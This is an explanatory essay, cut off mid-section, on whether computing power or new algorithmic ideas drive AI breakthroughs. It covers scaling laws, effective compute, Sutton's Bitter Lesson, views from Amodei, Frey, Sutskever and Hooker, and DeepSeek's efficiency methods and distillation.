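# Computing power and algorithmic research as sources of AI breakthroughs, and the role of data centres in spreading AI

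## What compute, algorithms, innovation and diffusion mean

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing power, or compute, and on research into better ways to use it. Researchers disagree about how the two are related. Some think abundant compute leads to new methods. Others think progress is limited by a shortage of good ideas, and that hardware only lets people exploit them. A third view is that the data centres now being built will mostly spread existing techniques.

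The disagreement matters to a government or company deciding how to spend a billion dollars on AI. It could buy chips, pay researchers, or help hospitals, factories and small firms use existing models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the computing cost of training one leading model at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, so the whole budget might not cover one such model. The buyer would also need skilled engineers, because large-scale training is difficult and, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cautions, plenty of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. There is also a case for spending on adoption, since medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years of approvals, integration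 and staff training before hospitals use it widely, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute can mean an amount of work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the capacity of a chip or building to do that work, measured in operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A data centre is a building full of networked computers, with power and cooling. The ones discussed here hold mostly AI chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time.

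An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The model makes a prediction or attempts a task, then an automatic procedure checks the result and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next attempt. A language model gains most of its basic knowledge by predicting text. This stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

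*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training a one-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁰ operations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, a million times as many.

Inference is the computation used to run a finished model, whether for a customer planning a trip or for one of the developer's own programmers. It used to need relatively little compute, but newer "reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute per question and often produces better answers to hard ones.

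*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, split their compute between serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to create models: experiments, generating artificial training data, training models that are never released, and the final training run that produces the released model. Published figures for the cost of training a model usually cover only that final run and leave out earlier failed attempts and small tests.

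Technology companies are now spending very large sums on AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion in total, not far below the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reported Bloomberg's count of longer-term commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which included $1.3 trillion in future leases, some running for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Not all of that money is for data centres, and the totals don't show how much of the capacity will go to research and how much to customers.

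### Scaling laws

An algorithm is a procedure for turning an input into a result. In AI, the term includes the design of the model, the rule that adjusts its parameters, and many smaller choices about how to train it. The best-known example is the Transformer, a 2017 design that lets a model give more weight to the parts of its input most relevant to the task. Nearly all leading models use some version of it.

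Given one such recipe, how much does extra compute help? Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. They found a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the experiments. Under a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3%, and increasing it tenfold cuts the loss by about 11%. To halve the loss, a developer would need roughly a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

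Researchers call this a scaling law. It holds only if the developer enlarges the model and its data along with the compute, and the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Still, it lets a company forecast roughly what a larger run will achieve before paying for it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) points out that the same curve implies diminishing returns, and that researchers have not settled on one formula for the later stages of training or for extra compute at inference.

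A scaling law also predicts a model's loss, or average error, rather than any particular skill. The loss can fall smoothly while the ability to solve one kind of problem appears suddenly, and researchers still cannot reliably predict when that will happen.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A better algorithm improves performance at every level of training compute. Researchers often express the size of that improvement in terms of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain as how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one.

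Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain loss, and a new method gets there with 10²⁰. The gain is 3. A lab can pocket the saving, or it can go on spending 3 × 10²⁰ operations and get a better model. If the gain holds at that size too, the result is what the old method would have delivered for 9 × 10²⁰. That larger number is the lab's effective compute:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × physical compute

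On the Kaplan curve, tripling effective compute lowers the loss by about 5%, whether the tripling comes from chips or from better algorithms. This is why chips and algorithms look interchangeable in so many charts.

Algorithmic progress usually means the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, as its benchmark. By 2019, matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times fewer operations, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Hardware at the classic Moore's law pace would have improved 11-fold over the same period. The two gains multiply, for a combined factor of 484. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that effective compute doubled roughly every nine months, using a method that also counts improvements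 in the software that drives the chips. Even within one well-studied field, the estimated rate therefore depends a good deal on what researchers count.

The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early method for training a model on human instructions and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions. It had no gain on many other language tests.

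The gain may also change with the size of the training run, which is a harder problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function, f(C), such that the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at C. If f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent. A method might give no gain in a small academic experiment, a threefold gain in a mid-sized run and a 20-fold gain in a large one. The Transformer's advantage over earlier designs seems to have grown in this way. Measured progress can then continue for years after an invention because companies keep enlarging their runs, even if nobody invents anything else.

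*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes and criticises the conventional model, C = A × T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the level of algorithms. Researchers can rarely observe A directly, so they infer it from the growth in capability that T doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity from growth that labour and capital don't explain. A therefore includes the effect of anything left out of T. If a method helps only at large scale, part of the gain credited to algorithms comes from the method and the additional compute together.

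Measures of algorithmic progress also include gains from better data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argued in February 2026 that data quality may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Ho also pointed to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Estimates usually count the small model's compute but not the large model's, which makes the small model look more efficient than it is. The measure still has some use, but rapid algorithmic progress is weak evidence that researchers are having good ideas at the same rate.

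### Innovation, diffusion and general-purpose technologies

Economists distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Stoneman (2022), in *Defining innovation*, describes invention as the generation of a new idea, and innovation in the narrow sense as turning that idea into a product or a way of producing things. Diffusion is the spread of the result among those who could use it. The Transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, was an invention. The first products that relied on it were innovations, and a law firm that adopts a chatbot this year is part of the technology's diffusion.

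"Innovation" can reasonably cover both the creation of a new method or product and its first practical use, because in AI the same company often does both. Diffusion has to include productive use, because a firm can adopt AI nominally by buying subscriptions that nobody uses.

Diffusion is no less important than innovation. Hall (2004) argues in *Innovation and Diffusion* that how fast and in what way a new technology spreads largely determines what it contributes to growth and welfare. If that holds for AI, a data centre could be a very good investment even if it never leads to a new algorithm.

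Innovation and diffusion are harder to separate for a general-purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), with the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as candidates. Many industries use such a technology, it has room to keep improving, and it makes research in the industries that adopt it more productive. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) extends the list to the factory system and even to chemical engineering as a discipline, so the technology need not be a machine. If AI is a general-purpose technology, its diffusion will lead to inventions in fields such as drug design or logistics, though not necessarily in AI. A data centre that mainly spreads AI could therefore also produce innovation.

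### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

"AI breakthrough" can mean a new learning method, a jump in what models can do, or a discovery made with AI. The Transformer was a new learning method. Bengio and colleagues mean a jump in capability when they write of "major breakthroughs" by reasoning systems, such as reaching gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. A discovery made with AI might be a proof or a molecule produced with a finished model whose design may be several years old.

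These events can happen separately. A lab that uses a familiar training method with ten times the compute may see a jump in capability. An idea can also produce a jump without additional training. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, on many tests, this technique improved performance as much as training with over nine times the compute would have. Anyone could copy the technique, but each answer then took about ten times as much compute to generate.

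Two of these meanings overlap when an AI system finds a better way to train AI systems, because its discovery is also a new learning method. This case matters most to those who expect compute to generate its own breakthroughs. An AI system's discovery of a proof or a molecule does not show that AI can find better training methods. Scaling laws do not show this either. They are good evidence that more compute produces a better model under a known training method, but they do not indicate where the next method will come from.

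## The case that computing power produces the breakthroughs

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of this position is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019) argued that 70 years of AI research showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective."

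His reason was the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the quickest way to get a better result is to build in what people already know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computing gets so much cheaper that a simple method able to use it overtakes the hand-built one. The built-in knowledge can also make a program more complicated and harder to scale up.

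Chess is his first example. Many researchers had tried to write programs that captured human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves and replies. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. Early programmers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but programs succeeded only when others used search at scale. These researchers combined it with a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which the program learned by playing against itself.

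In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some programs used built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that did far more calculation, and deep learning later relied on even more calculation and even less built-in knowledge. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture.

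Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much compute they get. He argued that researchers should build those in and let the program discover the rest. On this account, breakthroughs eventually come from scaling up search and learning.

### The big blob of compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he set out his version of this argument in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much, and listed seven things that do: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that still works at enormous scale, and two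 technical measures that keep the arithmetic stable.

Predicting the next token and earning rewards for reaching a goal are both objectives of that kind. Amodei said Anthropic now saw the same scaling from reinforcement learning as it had seen from text prediction. For instance, a model's score on mathematics contests rises with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points.

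Amodei expects broader training to produce broader ability because he saw this happen with text. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and performed poorly on other writing. Its successor was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to perform tasks it had not been trained on. Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt was about upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan and tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel.

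Anthropic earns its revenue from models built this way, which is a reason for some caution, although Amodei held the view well before the company had any revenue. Despite the list's name, only two of its items, raw compute and training time, are compute. People have to collect the data, devise the objective and work out how to keep the arithmetic stable. His claim is also mainly about jumps in capability. He thinks labs can get most of the way without new learning methods, which is different from thinking that compute will produce those methods.

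### How compute could lead to new methods

The simplest way computing power produces breakthroughs is by letting a lab run more experiments. Suppose one idea in 200 is useful. A lab with enough compute to test 100 ideas has about a 39% chance of finding at least one useful idea. With ten times the compute it can test 1,000, and the chance rises above 99%. This holds only if the lab's researchers have 1,000 different ideas worth testing.

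A lab could instead use the extra compute to make each experiment larger. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explains why that might help. A new method usually has to compete with an old one that people have carefully tuned. If the new method is scale-dependent, its advantage may be obvious only in a large trial. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. A badly built Transformer might then be 100 times better than the older design, rather than the 1,000 times better that a good one would be, but researchers would still notice it. Compute can therefore make up for a lack of "research taste", the judgement needed to pick promising ideas.

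Large experiments can also expose mistaken conclusions drawn from small ones. Forethought gives the example of filtering out poor training data, which one paper found helpful at small scale but harmful with enough compute.

Some methods may not work at all below a certain size. Forethought describes possible improvements as separate pools that become available as the largest training runs grow. A researcher with a small computer could therefore test the right idea properly and see no improvement. Forethought is unsure how far this picture holds for future methods. Part of its case is an analogy with the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations that no other primate brain can. The analogy is suggestive but weak evidence about training algorithms.

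Cheap computing power also makes old, impractical methods worth another try. Sutton gave Patel an example in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used temporal difference learning, which Sutton had invented. The program predicts who will win, and whenever a move raises its predicted chance of winning, that increase serves as a reward. This lets the program learn from each move without waiting for the end of the game. Sutton described AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go, as in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon's approach. He added that it was a lot of scaling up, and that AlphaGo also needed an innovation in how it searched.

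All of this speeds up the testing of ideas or widens the range of ideas that can succeed, but a person or an AI system doing research still has to think of them.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

The most important recent example is probably the training behind "reasoning" models. Forethought thinks this training has probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

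In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training program gives a language model a mathematics problem or a coding task that software can check. The model makes several attempts, writing out its reasoning each time, and the software marks each result right or wrong. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely, and repeats the process over a very large number of problems.

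Much of this was old. Sutton and others had worked out the main ways of learning from rewards decades earlier, and people already knew that language models do better when they write out their steps. The new part was that developers combined these ideas, applying reinforcement learning to a large language model's written reasoning, building collections of checkable problems for it to practise on, and using enough compute to generate huge numbers of attempts.

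The method seems to need a capable model to start from, because a model that never succeeds gives the training program nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% success rate has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, compared with about 0.006% for a model with a success rate of one in a million. A lab could keep running the weaker model, but it would need a million attempts on average for each success, against 100 for the better model. If both models cost the same per attempt, each success would be 10,000 times as expensive with the weaker one.

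The model also learns rather little from each success. Patel pointed out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) that an attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, while the reward at the end may carry only about one bit of information. Text prediction corrects the model at every token, so it is a much more efficient way to reach the point where the model starts to receive rewards. Patel argued that nobody could have used reinforcement learning alone to train a model from scratch to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that the model first had to learn from human writing.

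The direct evidence on model size is weaker. Forethought cites several studies in which small models failed to learn a wide enough range of behaviour, or levelled off far below larger and longer-trained ones. It calls this evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Reinforcement learning comes after a long sequence of other training stages, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effects of those stages. There is also no agreed measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of problem, which may be where reinforcement learning helps most.

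Still, the case fits the argument for compute quite well. A family of methods that would have achieved little with small language models became very valuable once large ones existed. But those large models depended on another human invention, training on text, and people also had to choose the problems and write the checkers.

### What Sutton's examples support

The history in *The Bitter Lesson* has the same mixture of hardware and invention. In his passage on speech recognition, Sutton wrote that computing power became plentiful and that "a means was found" to use it well. People had to find that means, just as they had to invent search and learning algorithms and build convolution, an idea about images, into vision networks. The essay is good evidence that methods able to use growing compute beat methods that can't, but much weaker evidence that growing compute produces those methods.

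Sutton does not seem to disagree. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he discussed the meaning of the lesson and said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", as long as those algorithms scale with computation.

Sutton's examples also can't show how long a field will have to wait for a breakthrough. Search won at chess with little help from learning, while Go also needed a learned value function. Go may have taken 20 years longer because it needed faster computers, or because no one had yet combined search and learning effectively, and the essay doesn't separate these explanations. It describes successes and omits any compute-heavy methods that failed, so it can't show how often scaling works. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

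### Sutton's case against large language models

Many supporters of scaling regard large language models as the bitter lesson's greatest success, but Sutton doubts it. He told Patel that these models imitate what people write, when they should be learning from the consequences of their own actions. He said they have no real goal, and so no standard for judging one response better than another. He accepted that they use massive computation, but said they also depend on human knowledge, which the internet holds in limited supply. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of researchers relying too heavily on what people already know.

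By 2026 he was calling them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He told Sequoia Capital that they were an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he thought made up 20 or 25% of intelligence. His main complaint was that a model's parameters stop changing once people start using it.

Updating a model after every new experience tends to destroy what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, called this "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He and Sutton propose letting each parameter learn at its own speed, so that most barely change, and continually adding units with random settings from which the network can develop new features.

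Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to pursue this work, and he and Javed founded Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they aim to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that running a trillion-parameter model on that much power would be impossible with current technology, and that the plan relies on five to ten years of cheaper and more efficient computing and on the right algorithms. Sutton admitted that month that he could not yet build his proposed design, and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). He still expects hardware to improve, but his company's success depends on finding a missing algorithm.

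Those who favour scaling think Sutton has set up a false choice. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero started from scratch and became even better, so the human data was unnecessary but did no great harm. Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which runs out but can power the move to something else. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* was sharper, calling Sutton's position "a form of essentialism", in which critics say that language models can never do something and then ignore examples of them doing it.

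Amodei conceded to Patel that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens while people learn from far fewer words. He guessed that the difference probably doesn't matter. A brain starts with structure that evolution gave it, while a model starts from random numbers, so training may have to build some of that structure. Finished models can also adapt well to new material in a long prompt, even though their parameters stay fixed.

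These replies are fairly convincing against the idea that language models are a dead end, but less convincing against the idea that something is missing from them. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asked why labs were paying for specially built exercises in using web browsers and Excel if a system that learns like a person was close. He had already predicted that if language models reach human-level AI first, the systems those models build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Success in mathematics doesn't show that nothing is missing either, because Sutton regards mathematics as a special case. A prover already has the rules, while an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions do.

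### Guaranteed, or only more likely

The strong claim is that enough compute guarantees breakthroughs, and a weaker one is that it makes them more likely and brings them sooner. Amodei comes closest to the strong claim, but only for jumps in capability, and even there he is only 90% confident. Sutton's line that leveraging computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run" sounds at least as strong. His later remarks are closer to the weaker claim, since he thinks that people still have to find the right algorithms and that the most popular current approach lacks some of them.

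On learning methods, Forethought makes the weaker claim quite firmly. As training runs grow, it expects some improvements to become so obvious that people could hardly avoid finding them. It therefore doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress while the runs kept growing, as a proposal called *AI 2040* envisages. The proposal would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035. Forethought thinks a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, because many improvements that might get around the cap would be of little use without larger runs.

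## The case that new ideas are the scarce ingredient

Computing power lets a lab test more ideas, and at a larger scale, but somebody has to come up with them first. People who think new ideas are now in short supply usually accept that AI needs computing power, but they think the leading companies already have enough of it to find the next method. They also worry that spending so much on one approach means other approaches don't get properly tested.

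### Exploration and scaling

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist and historian at Oxford, bases his version of the argument on economic history. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, his 2025 book *How Progress Ends* describes a recurring tension between decentralisation, which helps people explore new technologies, and the bureaucracy needed to scale them up.

Exploration benefits from decentralisation because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AI Bust*, Frey gave the example of a Soviet aircraft engineer with a new design, who could ask the Red Army for money and then perhaps two or three other bodies. If they all declined, the idea was abandoned. In 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista dominated search, the investment firm Bessemer turned Google down, but Google could try other investors.

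Suppose funders decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of backing a strange but good idea. The chance that at least one backs it is about 14% with three funders and above 99% with 100.

Central organisation works better once people know what they are trying to build. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Frey (2025) notes that Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980. About two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. Japan lost ground when the focus of innovation moved to software. In the United States, antitrust cases had separated IBM's software business from its hardware and broken up the telephone company AT&T, which gave newcomers room to experiment.

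Frey sees the same danger in AI. Large firms tend to use a new technology to do what they already do more cheaply, while small firms are more likely to try something new. If a few large firms own most of the compute, most of it will go into scaling up their existing methods. Frey told the World Economic Forum at Davos in 2026, in *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity*, that the era of scaling was coming to an end. He said the future might lie with small language models, symbolic AI (which works through explicit rules and logic), or a mixture, and he wants different players to bet on different approaches.

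His evidence that scaling is running out is weaker than his historical argument. The 2025 essay cites ARC, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which large language models scored about 5% despite growing 10,000-fold in five years, while leaner program-search methods passed 20%. But OpenAI's o3, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, had already passed 75% on the original version of ARC in December 2024. It used a newer training method and a great deal of inference compute, so the result can't be credited to ideas or compute alone.

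Frey's other example is Go, where amateurs beat the best programs by leading them into positions unlike any in their training. This shows that superhuman systems can be fragile, but researchers found the weakness by training another program to look for it.

The Transformer doesn't fit Frey's pattern very well either. Researchers at Google, already one of the world's largest companies, invented it, but OpenAI, which was then small, did more than Google to scale it up into the GPT models. OpenAI soon needed a large company, Microsoft, to pay for its computers.

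### Waiting for AI's James Watt

Frey told the World Economic Forum that people associate the steam engine with James Watt because he was the first to make it energy-efficient, and that "AI is still waiting for that moment." Before Watt added a separate condenser, steam engines burned so much coal that people used them for little except draining mines.

Frey expects better methods to use much less data and energy, because people can learn from a few examples while AI models need vast numbers. He told Info-Tech Research Group that how many of the data centres now being built will be needed depends on what that improvement looks like. He considers data centres a riskier investment than railways, highways or the electrical grid. The technology behind those was fairly mature when people built them, and AI hardware also seems to have a shorter life.

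Frey's analogy is useful, but it doesn't show whether a much more efficient way of learning would make today's chips redundant or more valuable. AI has already had some very large efficiency gains, such as the 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance, and developers responded by training bigger models.

### An age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has put research ahead of products. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

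He blames the age of scaling largely on incentives. Training a larger model on more text reliably gave a better model, so companies saw it as a low-risk investment. Paying researchers to find something new is much riskier. Everyone therefore started doing the same thing, and there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit." This is also a problem for Frey's remedy, because 100 companies pursuing the same approach explore little more than one company does.

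Sutskever thinks the bottleneck used to be computing power. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but could run only small demonstrations that convinced nobody. Computers are now large enough that a lab can probably prove an idea without the most compute in the world. AlexNet needed two graphics chips (GPUs), and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. He accepted that building the best possible system takes far more compute, but doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. On the Kaplan curve, 100 times the compute would cut the loss by about 21%.

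Sutskever thinks the missing ingredient is a better way to generalise. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with nobody scoring each attempt. Evolution might explain part of this, since our ancestors needed to see and move, but it is less likely to explain our ability in mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He therefore suspects that people have a better method of learning. He said he had opinions about what it was but couldn't discuss them. He also said that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would weaken his case because part of what looks like a better algorithm could be more compute.

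Patel objected that the Transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people came to rely on it as they tested it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would pick the next Transformer out of 50 candidates.

Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion and didn't have to spend it on serving customers or developing product features, so its research compute was closer to its rivals' than people assumed. Patel replied that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. At that rate, SSI's funding would last about six months. Sutskever said the larger companies divide their compute among many more projects, which is plausible. Even if SSI doesn't need the most compute, its plan still seems to need at least hundreds of millions of dollars' worth.

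### Which ideas get a trial

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has worked at Google and the AI company Cohere, is more concerned about ideas people already have. She introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives (Hooker, 2020).

Neural networks struggled for decades because ordinary processors suited them poorly, even though researchers had worked out much of the theory by the 1980s. GPUs, designed for graphics, turned out to be very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, the main operation in a neural network. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

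Ideas that are still losing the lottery are harder to identify. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which try to represent how the parts of an object fit together but ran poorly on chips suited to more conventional networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a newer candidate, text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise and refines a whole passage over several steps. It also points out that the lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that existing chips run well.

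If Hooker is right, good ideas may be fairly common, but researchers lack suitable hardware for testing the unusual ones. Her history partly supports the case for compute, because neural networks needed better hardware before they could succeed. But it also suggests that buying more of the same chips will help most with ideas that already suit them.

In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker questions how much increasing a model's size still improves its performance. She points out that Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon, with 180 billion, and that many other small models beat much larger ones. She credits better data and techniques such as instruction tuning, distillation and step-by-step reasoning, most of which add little training compute.

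Parameter counts make the reduction in compute look bigger than it was. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon about 38 × 10²³. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used almost a fifth of the compute. That is still a large improvement in a short time. The comparison also doesn't show what Meta's methods could do with more compute, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 was considerably better than the 8-billion one.

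People had announced the end of scaling before. In December 2024, *Is AI progress slowing down?* called such announcements premature and warned against trusting industry leaders who kept changing their minds about scaling. Sutskever and Hooker, like Amodei, run companies whose success depends on their forecasts. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the investor Philipp Dubach wrote that Hooker was either early to a major insight or about to be "very publicly wrong."

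### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, is a useful test of whether ideas can make up for poor access to chips. US export rules barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which are chips Nvidia had made for China with slower connections between them.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In this design, called a "mixture of experts", a small part of the network selects which groups of parameters to use. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many, but the real saving was smaller because such a model would probably have performed better.

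DeepSeek also had to save memory. As a language model writes, it stores information about all the earlier text. DeepSeek compressed this information with a method called multi-head latent attention, and reported that its V2 model needed 93% less memory to store it than its previous model. For V3, it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. Its engineers also wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were calculating, so the slow connections caused less delay.

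DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, performed about as well but took 31 million chip-hours on the unrestricted H100, about 11 times as many.

DeepSeek followed with a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Some reinforcement learning methods need a second large model to predict how much reward the first will get. DeepSeek instead had its model answer the same problem several times and compared each answer's score with the group's average, which made the second model unnecessary.

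Frey presents DeepSeek as an innovative outsider without strong political connections. Yet mixtures of experts and low-precision arithmetic were older ideas, and OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months before R1. Much of what DeepSeek achieved was making known approaches far cheaper, a kind of process improvement Frey usually associates with large, established firms. Watt's condenser also improved efficiency, so the line between exploring and scaling is perhaps less clear than Frey's argument requires.

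The $5.6 million figure also understates DeepSeek's compute, because it leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of buying chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation. If so, V3's training run used about 4% of them.

DeepSeek still acts as though it needs more computing power. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes plans to train DeepSeek's next major model mainly on Huawei hardware.

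DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips, The Information reported in *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. On 1 December 2026, it also released as open source the software it uses to run models on Huawei's current chips. Developers had long tuned such software for Nvidia, Chu (2026) explains in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a report in China's state-run Global Times. DeepSeek is trying to make the next generation of hardware suit its own methods, which would give them an advantage in what Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

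### What DeepSeek may have learned from other models

Another objection is that Chinese companies got some of their ideas, or at least their models' abilities, by distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

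In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. This method, called distillation, appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. The researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

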